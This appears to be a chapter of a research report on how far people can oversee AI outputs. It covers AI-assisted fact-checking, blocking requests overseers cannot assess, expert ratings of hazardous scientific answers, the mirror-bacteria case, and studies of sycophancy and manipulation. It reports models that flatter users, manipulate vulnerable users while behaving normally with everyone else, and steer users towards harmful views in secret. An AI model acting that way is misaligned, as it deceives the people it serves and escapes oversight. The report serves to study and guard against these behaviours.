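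So AI help can make oversight more accurate even when the AI is better than the overseer, but a developer has to keep testing whether it still does. The experiment also differs from judging harm, because checking a fact is mostly a matter of seeing what is there, and anyone who searched well enough could find the correct answer. Leike reported in 2026 that his team had made little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, despite concentrating its oversight research on them for much of 2025. Deciding whether a company should have put its customers' records at risk looks like a fuzzy task.

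Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though he thinks a lot will break down once models are far superhuman. A commenter replying to Hubinger under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that today's models are clever and well-behaved enough to monitor the next generation. If each generation could reliably monitor its successor, people would never have to judge a system far beyond them without help. But an error that one generation misses may pass to the next, and people would be less and less able to find it.

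### Refusing what nobody can assess

An overseer who can't judge an output, even with help, can reject it. Leike describes an AI that writes a program which works only if a certain number is prime. The AI has a reliable hunch that the number is prime, but no proof. A second AI points out that the proof is missing, and the overseer rejects the program. She is safe whether the hunch was correct or the first AI was trying to insert a fault.

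Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 specialist requests, and its overseer cannot assess 500 of them. Ten of those 500 are dangerous, and none of the others are. If she blocks all 500, she stops every dangerous request but also turns away 490 legitimate ones, or 49 for each dangerous one. Blocking them all is justified if a dangerous answer could start an epidemic, but not if the worst likely result is a flooded bathroom.

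The loss from blocking requests the overseer can't assess is also likely to grow. As AI gets more capable, more of its work will be beyond her, including much of what people most want from it. If she can't assess 5,000 of the 10,000 requests, blocking those 5,000 means losing half of the assistant's usefulness. Leike concedes that the loss could be substantial, but he thinks it would matter less for an AI that does alignment research inside a company, since such a system, unlike an assistant sold to the public, does not have to compete for customers.

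This assumes that the overseer knows which 500 requests are beyond her. An unrecognised error is a wrong judgement of harm that she is confident in, so nothing prompts her to be cautious. Suppose that six of the ten dangerous requests look like routine chemistry and are among the 9,500 she believes she understands. When she blocks the 500 that puzzle her, she now stops four dangerous requests and 496 legitimate ones, and she approves the other six dangerous requests. Being stricter about doubtful cases won't help, because she has no doubts about these six.

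Most of the errors left in Google DeepMind's experiment escaped in this way. The AI fact-checker misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. It had low confidence in about 111 of those verdicts, so people reviewed them. It was confident in the other 125, so nobody checked them. The best combination of AI and human verdicts scored 91.3%, which left about 167 errors, and the AI had been confident about three-quarters of them. Better human judges would not have caught those errors, because people never saw them.

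Training may make an overseer's unrecognised errors more common. A preference model learns its raters' systematic errors, and Yudkowsky points out that it will then give higher scores to outputs that trigger them. An overseer who rarely makes confident mistakes about ordinary outputs could therefore make many more about outputs from a model trained on those scores.

Developers can at least measure how often people miss harmful answers. Leike suggests making a model's answers deliberately worse and checking whether people notice. If an overseer confidently approves 30 out of 100 answers with a planted danger, her confidence is a poor guide to when she should refuse, and the developer can bring in someone better qualified or block more kinds of request. But researchers can plant only dangers that somebody already knows about.

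## Can experts recognise danger in new scientific knowledge?

Somebody has already listed the dangers in much of chemistry and biology. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, names controlled compounds and the precursors used to make them. An expert who reads an AI's answer about a listed compound knows that it needs care, but she still has to judge how far the answer would help someone misuse the compound. This can be difficult because most such knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. If nobody has identified a danger, it won't be on any list, and an answer that involves it may look like ordinary science. Researchers have measured fairly well how experts judge listed dangers, but they know very little about how well experts recognise unidentified ones.

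### Scoring answers about listed dangers

For *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 fields, from chemistry to law, starting from regulated substances and documented incidents. Three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise then judged AI answers to 173 such questions. They checked the facts in each answer and scored it out of four for executability (how complete and workable it was as a set of instructions) and out of four for net-new risk (how far it went beyond what someone could find and piece together from public sources). Finally, each rater gave the answer an overall harm score from 1 to 5.

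The raters agreed much more on the two components than on overall harm. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters, was 0.811 for executability, 0.768 for net-new risk and only 0.568 for overall harm. The raters gave the overall mark after working through the components, so they probably understood the answers in much the same way but weighed the components differently. For example, they may disagree about whether full instructions for something mildly dangerous are more harmful than an outline of a catastrophe without any usable detail. Li and colleagues also attribute the disagreement to weighing, not a lack of expertise. Similarly, crowdworkers judging everyday replies agreed more about safety and helpfulness separately than about a single preference.

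To avoid relying on the overall mark, Li and colleagues calculate a score:

$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

Here $H$ is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. $E$ and $N$ are the marks for executability and net-new risk. Alpha for the raters' composite scores was 0.832, but some of that agreement may be automatic, because three AI models set $H$ by majority vote and raters who used the formula all used the same $H$, whatever they thought of the answer.

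The formula also settles by assumption the issue that divided the raters. Suppose a question has the top severity, 5. An answer with 4 for executability and 1 for net-new risk scores 5 × 5/8, or about 3.1, and so does an answer with 1 for executability and 4 for net-new risk. The first might be a complete procedure found in any textbook, and the second a vague hint at something nobody has published. A biosecurity official might worry far more about the hint, and more expertise in chemistry would not show that she was wrong.

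AI judges also did better when the judgement was broken into components. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate executability without a checklist, its agreement with the experts was 0.548 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. A checklist written for each question raised agreement to 0.764. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) similarly gave their two human annotators definitions of the critical details before asking how much each biomedical answer disclosed.

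Experts can judge listed dangers fairly consistently once someone has told them what to look for, but the work is slow. Each SciHazard sample took an average of 1.47 hours, so 173 samples would take about 254 hours, plus 0.62 hours per sample for each round of review. At that rate, experts are more useful for checking AI judges than for doing the labelling themselves.

### When the model knows more than the expert

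An expert rating an answer's executability has to know whether the instructions would work, and the best models now outperform most experts on some questions of this kind. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems, even within the virologists' own specialisms.

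Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology a series of computer-based tasks. With access to AI models, these novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Models working alone often did better still. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even experts are losing the ability to evaluate models reliably.

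The experts faced a harder test in this comparison than they would as overseers. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult a model or a colleague, whereas the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The experts also had to solve the problems rather than check somebody else's solutions. An expert who can't solve a problem about a dangerous pathogen can usually still see that it concerns one. If she can't tell whether the instructions would work, she at least knows she is unsure and can refuse.

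Another option is to stop asking experts how dangerous an answer looks and measure what people can do with it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that people in safety tests mostly act as outside judges. Google, for instance, asked experts whether two of its Gemini systems had accurately answered 50 adversarial questions. Vaccaro and colleagues would instead have people attempt safe stand-ins for harmful tasks, with and without the AI, and calculate

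$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

This ratio is called uplift. A value of 1 means the AI gave no help. They suggest 5 as an example of the smallest uplift worth worrying about, and want trials large enough to detect it.

Zhang and colleagues' result of 4.16 is just below that, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio also doesn't show how many people end up able to do the task. Uplift is 5 whether success rises from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%. An uplift trial can't settle how much uplift is too much, so a developer still has to decide that.

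A computer-based test also can't show whether a novice could do the work at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this question, the largest public one on dual-use synthetic biology. Comparable hands-on studies had ten participants at most. The researchers registered their plans in advance and had independent adjudicators assess the results. The trial can show how much mid-2025 models helped novices with the chosen tasks. It is weak evidence about later models, and even weaker evidence about judging harm, because it didn't test whether an overseer reading the novices' conversations could tell the dangerous answers from the useless ones.

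Developers use uplift trials to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. In its own trials of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply a stricter safety level. The thresholds leave much to judgement. OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Anthropic whether its models "significantly help" people to deploy such weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues found that companies put such promises into practice with different tasks and criteria, so their conclusions are hard to compare.

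A threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapon is even harder to test. Researchers must choose the task and define success before an uplift trial begins, which they can do only for a danger they already know about. To test whether a model could reveal an unidentified danger, they would need a danger that they know about but the model has no information on. They have had at least one such opportunity.

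### A danger that specialists overlooked

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that scientists have produced only some of the parts.

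In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria. Immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The group, which included immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists, could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. A 299-page technical report set out the analysis.

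Most of these scientists at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the group, writes that all 43 people who wrote the two documents had been sceptical that mirror bacteria could flourish in the wild, though elsewhere in the same paper he says "most". Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day.

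The researchers already knew that a mirror bacterium would probably resist the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria. They liked this property because such viruses can ruin factories that use bacteria to make drugs, but they failed to foresee what else would follow from it. Katarzyna Adamala told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that the applications that had drawn her and her colleagues to the field were now the reasons they feared it.

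A scientist who had worked towards mirror cells writes in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that they had concentrated on making mirror molecules, a small part of the project, and lacked the training to consider what mirror cells would mean for ecosystems or human health. A developer that sends each AI output to the most relevant specialist could easily miss dangers in the same way, because a specialist in making something may know little about what it would do outside the laboratory.

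Other people had raised the question long before. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, James Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter to *Science* which warned that mirror life would be immune to attack by normal life and asked scientists to consider this before starting work on it. A magazine article made a similar point in 2010. So some people had recognised the danger, but nobody had studied it thoroughly, and the people best placed to create it had mostly not taken it seriously.

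### Twelve biologists with an hour each

Just before the warning appeared, Esvelt had an unusual test case, a danger that he and his co-authors had analysed in detail in a report no AI model could have read. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes his test. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He asked twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, what would happen if someone created and released a mirror version of a common gut bacterium. Each had an hour. Ten could use web search and Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from October 2024, and the other two had only web search.

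Esvelt had the answers graded out of 100 against the report's conclusions and the mechanisms behind them. For comparison, he graded the 2010 magazine article and summaries that two models wrote after he had questioned them himself.

| Who or what produced the answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search (average) | 28.5 |
| Two biologists with web search only (average) | 43.5 |
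| Magazine article from 2010 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 80.2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

Sonnet could evidently work out most of the report's conclusions, but the biologists did not elicit them. It often told them that mirror bacteria could not grow, and most seem to have accepted this. Esvelt knew enough to keep questioning Sonnet. An overseer who asks a model whether something is safe may therefore get a reassuring answer even when the model could have found the danger, as the owners of the diamond feared.

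Esvelt interprets the results as stages. At the first, where he places Haiku, a model cannot explain a new danger even to someone who already knows of it. At the second, it can explain the danger only to such a person, as Sonnet did. A later model might reach the third stage and reveal the danger to an expert who suspects nothing, and a still later one might reveal it to someone with no training. He hopes developers can use the second stage as a warning that the third is near, but acknowledges that a new model might skip a stage.

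At the last two stages, a model that can reveal a new danger to an unsuspecting expert could also tell an overseer about it, if she asks and it answers honestly. If the model is dishonest or nobody thinks to ask, it would give the knowledge to its users without the overseer learning of it.

These findings rest on little data. The experiment covered one danger, and the web-search group had only two people. Its higher average was not significantly different from the other group's, so the result doesn't show that the AI made biologists worse at the task. Esvelt, who questioned the model, had also co-written the report behind the answer key. He tried not to give anything away but concedes that he can't be sure he succeeded, and he knew which tangents to avoid. Sonnet did the grading, including that of its own summary. The experiment also dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence of what current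 models would do.

The score also doesn't quite measure whether someone would have noticed the danger, because the answer key rewarded detailed explanations. Most participants did recognise that natural predators might leave mirror bacteria alone. An overseer doesn't need 80 points. It might be enough for her to be suspicious and send the matter to someone better qualified. But Esvelt asked the participants outright what would happen if the organism got out, and an overseer usually doesn't get that prompt. She would be more likely to read a technical answer about one of the steps, and would have to think of the question herself.

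Researchers can't simply repeat the test with newer models, because those models have presumably learned about the report in training. Esvelt mentions an even smaller pilot, run by a developer that knew of the report in advance. In that pilot, another leading model apparently also failed to reveal the danger to unsuspecting experts. For future tests, he suggests having biologists with undisclosed worries about other dangers examine new models under strict security. Finding such people and keeping their secrets would be difficult.

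### Experts still disagree

Esvelt's answer key assumes that the 2024 report is right, but some scientists think the report exaggerates the danger. One of them, Dr Perrin, complained that there had been too little discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs that could help, according to an association of American immunologists (AAI, 2025). A speaker at a National Academies workshop argued that the probability of catastrophe was hard to evaluate but likely much lower than the report claimed, and that scientists needed much more research before considering a moratorium.

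The most detailed exchange concerns whether mirror bacteria could survive in nature. *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a 2026 preprint, uses mathematical models of ecosystems to argue that they would find too little usable food and would lose out to the organisms already there. It concludes that they are highly unlikely to establish themselves widely. Agashe, Binder and colleagues replied in July 2026, in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*, that this conclusion holds only in the models where mirror bacteria die off as fast as natural ones. Mirror bacteria can spread in the models where natural enemies attack only natural bacteria, and in many real environments such enemies are a main cause of bacterial death. Agashe and colleagues are defending a report they helped write, but they seem to be right that the preprint's conclusion goes further than its models support.

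If the sceptics are right, the experts who warned about mirror bacteria raised a false alarm. An experiment is unlikely to settle the question, because the decisive one would be to make and release a mirror bacterium. This challenges the idea that a group of experts can judge any harm if given a year. Such groups have had well over a year since the warning, and they agree that a mirror bacterium spreading unchecked would be terrible, but they still disagree about how likely that is.

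An overseer deciding today whether an AI may help with mirror bacteria could reasonably refuse before experts agree. Adamala and colleagues argue that the bacteria would have limited benefits and that researchers can make useful mirror molecules in other ways, though the sceptical speaker at the National Academies thought people were overlooking a great deal of good. Despite this disagreement, the overseer now knows to ask whether the work is dangerous, whereas in 2018 she would most likely have had no reason to hesitate.

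### Finding a danger before anyone builds it

Optimists can fairly reply that the system worked. A group of experts identified the danger of mirror bacteria at least a decade, by their own estimate, before anyone could have created them. They then persuaded their colleagues, including those whose research was at stake. In an article for Think Global Health, members of the group write that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Experts recognised this danger before anyone was harmed, whereas many earlier chemicals and drugs injured people first.

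This success was partly luck, which affects how far it would carry over to knowledge produced by AI. Ornes recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the organisation began to fund Esvelt's biosecurity research, and he started reading about mirror life. The published warning came about five years later and needed specialists from many fields. If AI systems proposed one idea a week that deserved as much study, and each study took five years, about 260 studies would be in progress at any time.

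Most ideas would not need anything like this. The 1992 letter raised the main worry in a sentence or two, and an overseer could perhaps ask a few simple questions about any new organism or material, such as what would normally keep it in check. AI could help with both the questions and the longer studies, but it may help least where the science is newest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that current models predict the behaviour of mirror components poorly because they have little data to learn from.

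The decade of warning was also specific to this danger. Making a mirror bacterium would require large investments and several major technical advances, so scientists had time to change their minds. If an AI described something dangerous that a competent person could make next month with ordinary equipment, a correct verdict after five years would come too late. We also can't infer from one success how often experts succeed, because we can only count the dangers that somebody has noticed.

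### Deciding by who asks

An overseer might avoid some of these judgements by looking at who is asking instead of at the answer. A question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise could come from someone designing a vaccine or from someone who wants to make a virus more harmful. Both could ask it in the same words, and both could claim to work on vaccines. Wybitul (2025) therefore argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a developer should verify who the user is.

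Under this proposal, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and level of risk, and the developer would decide what proof each category requires. Basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, an identity check might unlock ordinary laboratory protocols, and only someone with a biosafety certificate could ask about the riskiest topics. When the model began an answer in a restricted category, a separate check would stop the answer or record it for review if the user lacked the right credentials.

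Wybitul estimates that even a crude version of the proposal, requiring verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. An identity check would cost less than two dollars per user. No experiment has tested the proposal, and Wybitul acknowledges that it could expose people's questions to surveillance and shut out legitimate researchers in countries that don't issue the certificates. Some harmful knowledge may also be inseparable from the knowledge that harmless work requires.

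For dangers already on a list, checking who is asking seems better than judging the text alone. An expert no longer has to guess from a question whether the person asking means well. She still has to decide which topics are dangerous, but she can do that once for a whole category, with plenty of time and help from colleagues in other fields.

Restricting certain questions to vetted users would help less with a danger that nobody has identified. Before 2024, the experts choosing which questions to restrict would probably have had no special reason to include those about mirror bacteria. Even if they had restricted all advanced synthetic biology, the people most likely to create a mirror bacterium would have passed every check, because they were established scientists at good institutions, with the proper certificates and no wish to hurt anyone. A broad restriction would still have kept the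 knowledge from people with worse intentions. The developer would also have had a record of who had asked about it, and could at least have warned those people once the danger came to light.

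## Can people recognise manipulation and harm that builds slowly?

Flattery and manipulation are harder to judge than instructions for making a poison, because they influence the person judging them. Reading the instructions doesn't make a chemist more inclined to think the poison is safe. But the person who rates an assistant's answer is often the user it flattered, and the flattery may have influenced the rating. The harm may also be absent from any single conversation and appear only after weeks or months, when somebody has stopped apologising to friends or has come to believe something false.

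Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The Decoder gives a mild example. Someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer on the forum Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o said it had not been wrong and called the person's intention to clean up commendable. Few overseers would mark that reply as harmful. But if the same person got a similar reply about every quarrel for a year, the replies together could do harm, even though an overseer might reasonably pass each one.

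### Users prefer the answer that flatters

The example comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which measured how common such answers are and how they affect people. The study gave 11 models three kinds of prompt: requests for advice, Reddit posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On the requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with 51% of the Reddit writers and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

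Cheng and colleagues sum this up by saying that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The figure seems to average the gaps in percentage points, since nobody can be 49% more likely to do something that people did in 0% of cases, as with the Reddit posts. (Cheng and colleagues gave it as 50% in a preprint of October 2025, which had one experiment fewer.)

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit voters had found them at fault, and read a reply that either affirmed them or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model whose replies either affirmed their actions or expressed disapproval.

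| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt more in the right after affirming replies | 62% | 43% | 25% |
| Less willing to apologise or make amends | 28% | 21% | 10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for advice. They often described the affirming model as objective, fair or honest.

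The experiments had no neutral condition, so disapproving replies may have caused some of the difference by making people less sure of themselves. It is also hard to tell how many people in the third experiment ended up worse off, because they described their own conflicts, nobody heard the other side, and some may have owed no apology. The imagined disputes did have an outside verdict, and the replies had a larger effect there, but the people taking part had nothing at stake.

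People's approval of an AI may depend less on flattery than on a lack of candour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model: one instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and a default with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. About 200 people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and about 200 others used one to get comments on emails they had written.

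Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the default. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small preference. A developer following these ratings would mainly learn to avoid candour, not to add flattery. The emails were equally good whichever version people used, so preferring an agreeable assistant did not measurably worsen them.

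The same preference shows up in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own values, or lead the user to act against them. Distorted beliefs were the most common kind, and severe cases of them appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some severe cases, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote out complete romantic messages and told users when to send them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases got a larger share of thumbs-up than usual.

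Some users who had sent messages written by the assistant later recognised what had happened, writing that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Users rated such exchanges lower than usual when they appeared to have acted on them, except where the exchange had distorted their beliefs. This makes sense, because someone who has accepted a conspiracy theory thinks the assistant told them the truth, while someone who regrets a message can compare it with what they would have written.

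### What happens when developers train on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that it praised almost anything. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

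OpenAI's usual tests had looked good before the release, and users who tried the update had liked it. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it released the update on the basis of the favourable results. So some people did recognise the problem in advance, but OpenAI gave their judgement less weight than the approval of users the model was flattering.

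About six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had found a worse effect of training on approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained on ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate those users into rating them well. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. Using an AI judge to filter out bad replies during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

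A model that singles out vulnerable users is hard to catch by sampling. If it manipulates 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36% chance of seeing no manipulation ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). She would do better to start with users who seem vulnerable, but she would need to know which weakness the model exploits.

A developer can replace users' ratings with those of a preference model. But Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the reply more likely to distort the user's beliefs or choices. Such models learn from people who mostly judge one reply at a time, so they may well have learned the same short-term preferences.

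### Do users notice?

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens, but the study it cites for this doesn't show it. That study, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy and analysed how people there had detected it. Such a search mostly finds people who have noticed sycophancy, so it can't show how many have not.

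Users in the study noticed the behaviour mostly by comparing replies, because they could learn little from any single one. One user proposed business ideas that he knew were bad and saw that ChatGPT supported all of them. Others put the same question to a different chatbot, or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. Even then, they disagreed about whether the behaviour was bad. By a rough word count, positive feelings about it were about as common as serious concern, and some people credited the constant validation with getting them through a crisis.

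Jiang and colleagues' own experiments help to explain why people can learn so little from a single reply. They asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad, 30 times for each choice, and kept the questions on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked those questions again, mentioning that the user leaned towards the opposite verdict. The models changed their verdict to match the user's in 5% to 56% of replies, depending on the model.

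The researchers then tested whether software could pick out the changed verdicts from the text of the reply. The best detector scored 70 on average, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. Two small AI models used as judges scored 59 and 54. Jiang and colleagues had told the models not to mention the user's preference at the start of a reply, which made the task harder than it might be in practice. But a reply in their setup is sycophantic only because the model would have told somebody else the opposite, so it can look just like an honest one.

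An overseer reading one conversation can't see this kind of flattery, however perceptive she is. A developer can easily find it by asking the question both ways, as Jiang and colleagues did to build their test. Detecting it therefore depends more on access to the model than on human competence.

### Persuaded, manipulated or harmed

People can change their minds without being manipulated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they can endorse. Neither manipulation nor rational persuasion is necessary or sufficient for harm. The flattering GPT-4o fits the definition of manipulation awkwardly, because it is unclear whose goal the flattery served.

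AI systems are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with either an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the last experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more to Save the Children than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

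The donors were persuaded, but it is hard to see how they were harmed. Whether the AI manipulated them depends on whether its claims were true and whether the donors understood what it was trying to do. The size of their donations does not measure either of these.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures harm in the process separately from harm in the outcome, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It measures process harm by counting the manipulative cues in a model's replies, and outcome harm by changes in people's beliefs or behaviour. An overseer can look for the cues in a transcript. The changes in belief or behaviour are a measure of persuasion, so someone still has to decide whether the new belief or behaviour is worse than the old one.

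People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing when they were told false things. Whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Persuasion depended instead on the number of claims, and an unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation. A person can't check that many during a 14-minute chat, though an overseer with a day and a library could.

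The AI lost its advantage when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. It then made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. An overseer who has to argue with the system she is judging could impose the same limits, but the system would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

### Effects over weeks and months

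To find out whether persuasion or flattery does lasting harm, an overseer needs to follow people over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders who had argued for the same positions no longer had a detectable effect. Testing people only right after the conversation would have greatly overstated the lasting influence of one chat, but we can infer little from this result about people who talk to an AI every day.

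In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 1,364 Americans spend three weeks either discussing personal matters with an AI every other day or not using one. The AI was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI.

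The difference is small, about a fifth of the usual spread between people, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. The sycophantic group also spent as much time with others as the neutral group did. The dissatisfaction seems to have come from comparing friends with an AI that was easier to talk to, rather than from flattery turning people against whoever they had quarrelled with. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more. When another 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

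Other results are more reassuring. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which an AI that sought a relationship with the user had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. But people who had emotional conversations with the AI ended the month in worse emotional health than others, a difference that did not appear after one conversation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being, but its estimates of a direct link are close to zero. Among people who kept using their chatbot, neither how intensively they used it nor how much they confided in it predicted their later well-being.

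So a short test can overstate an effect or miss it. Short tests exaggerated the lasting effect of a political argument and missed the effect of a month of emotional conversations. The randomised trials of repeated use lasted three or four weeks, which is too short to show how such use affects a friendship or a marriage.

### Labels that arrive too late

Suppose that a certain style of conversation does harm that takes 12 months to measure, and that a developer replaces its model every three months. Researchers start following the first model's users on the day of its release. By the time they report, giving the developer its first label for this harm, it has trained four more models. In general, if a label takes $L$ months and the developer replaces its model every $r$ months, it trains $L/r$ more models before the first label arrives.

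The example is plausible. Huang and colleagues tested chatbots against a code for healthy social behaviour, including three Claude Opus models released between February and September 2026, on average about three and a half months apart. A real study would also need time to recruit people and publish. Meanwhile, the harm continues. If one conversation in 2,000 contributed to it, an assistant that held 10 million conversations a day would have about 1.8 million such conversations by the end of the year.

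A late label can still be useful if new models behave like old ones. Those three Claude models broke Huang and colleagues' code about equally often, in 30.8% of checks for the first and 28.6% for the last, so a finding about the first would probably have applied to the others. But xAI's Grok models fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months, so a year-long study of an early model's users would have described a product that had since changed a great deal. The delay is most damaging when each generation brings a new slow-building harm, because researchers then never catch up.

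Developers could watch for early signs instead. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people soon became more inclined to ask the AI for advice, and the change lasted all three weeks, so a few days might have been enough to detect it. Someone must first run at least one long study to know that an early sign predicts harm. Once developers train models to do well on that sign, it may stop predicting the harm, much as approval stopped being a good guide to quality.

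Huang and colleagues' benchmark lets a developer check a new model for known bad habits before release, and the best recent models do much better on it than older ones. The habits become more common as a conversation goes on, so the researchers also test conversations of up to five turns. But they leave out the parts of their code that concern long-term use.

### Asking someone other than the user

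Outsiders recognised most of these harms quite easily. Reddit voters could tell who had behaved badly, some of OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong, and academic researchers needed only ordinary methods to show the effects of flattery. So perhaps people are competent to judge this kind of harm, and developers have been asking the wrong people. If so, the remedy is to give less weight to users' ratings and more to the judgments of people the assistant hasn't flattered.

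Users can also get outside help during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI that was secretly steering them towards a harmful view. Some of them used an interface that marked manipulative passages, named the tactic and explained what the AI's goal might be. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the harmful view than those of people without the interface. A participant in an earlier trial said that the labels explained "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

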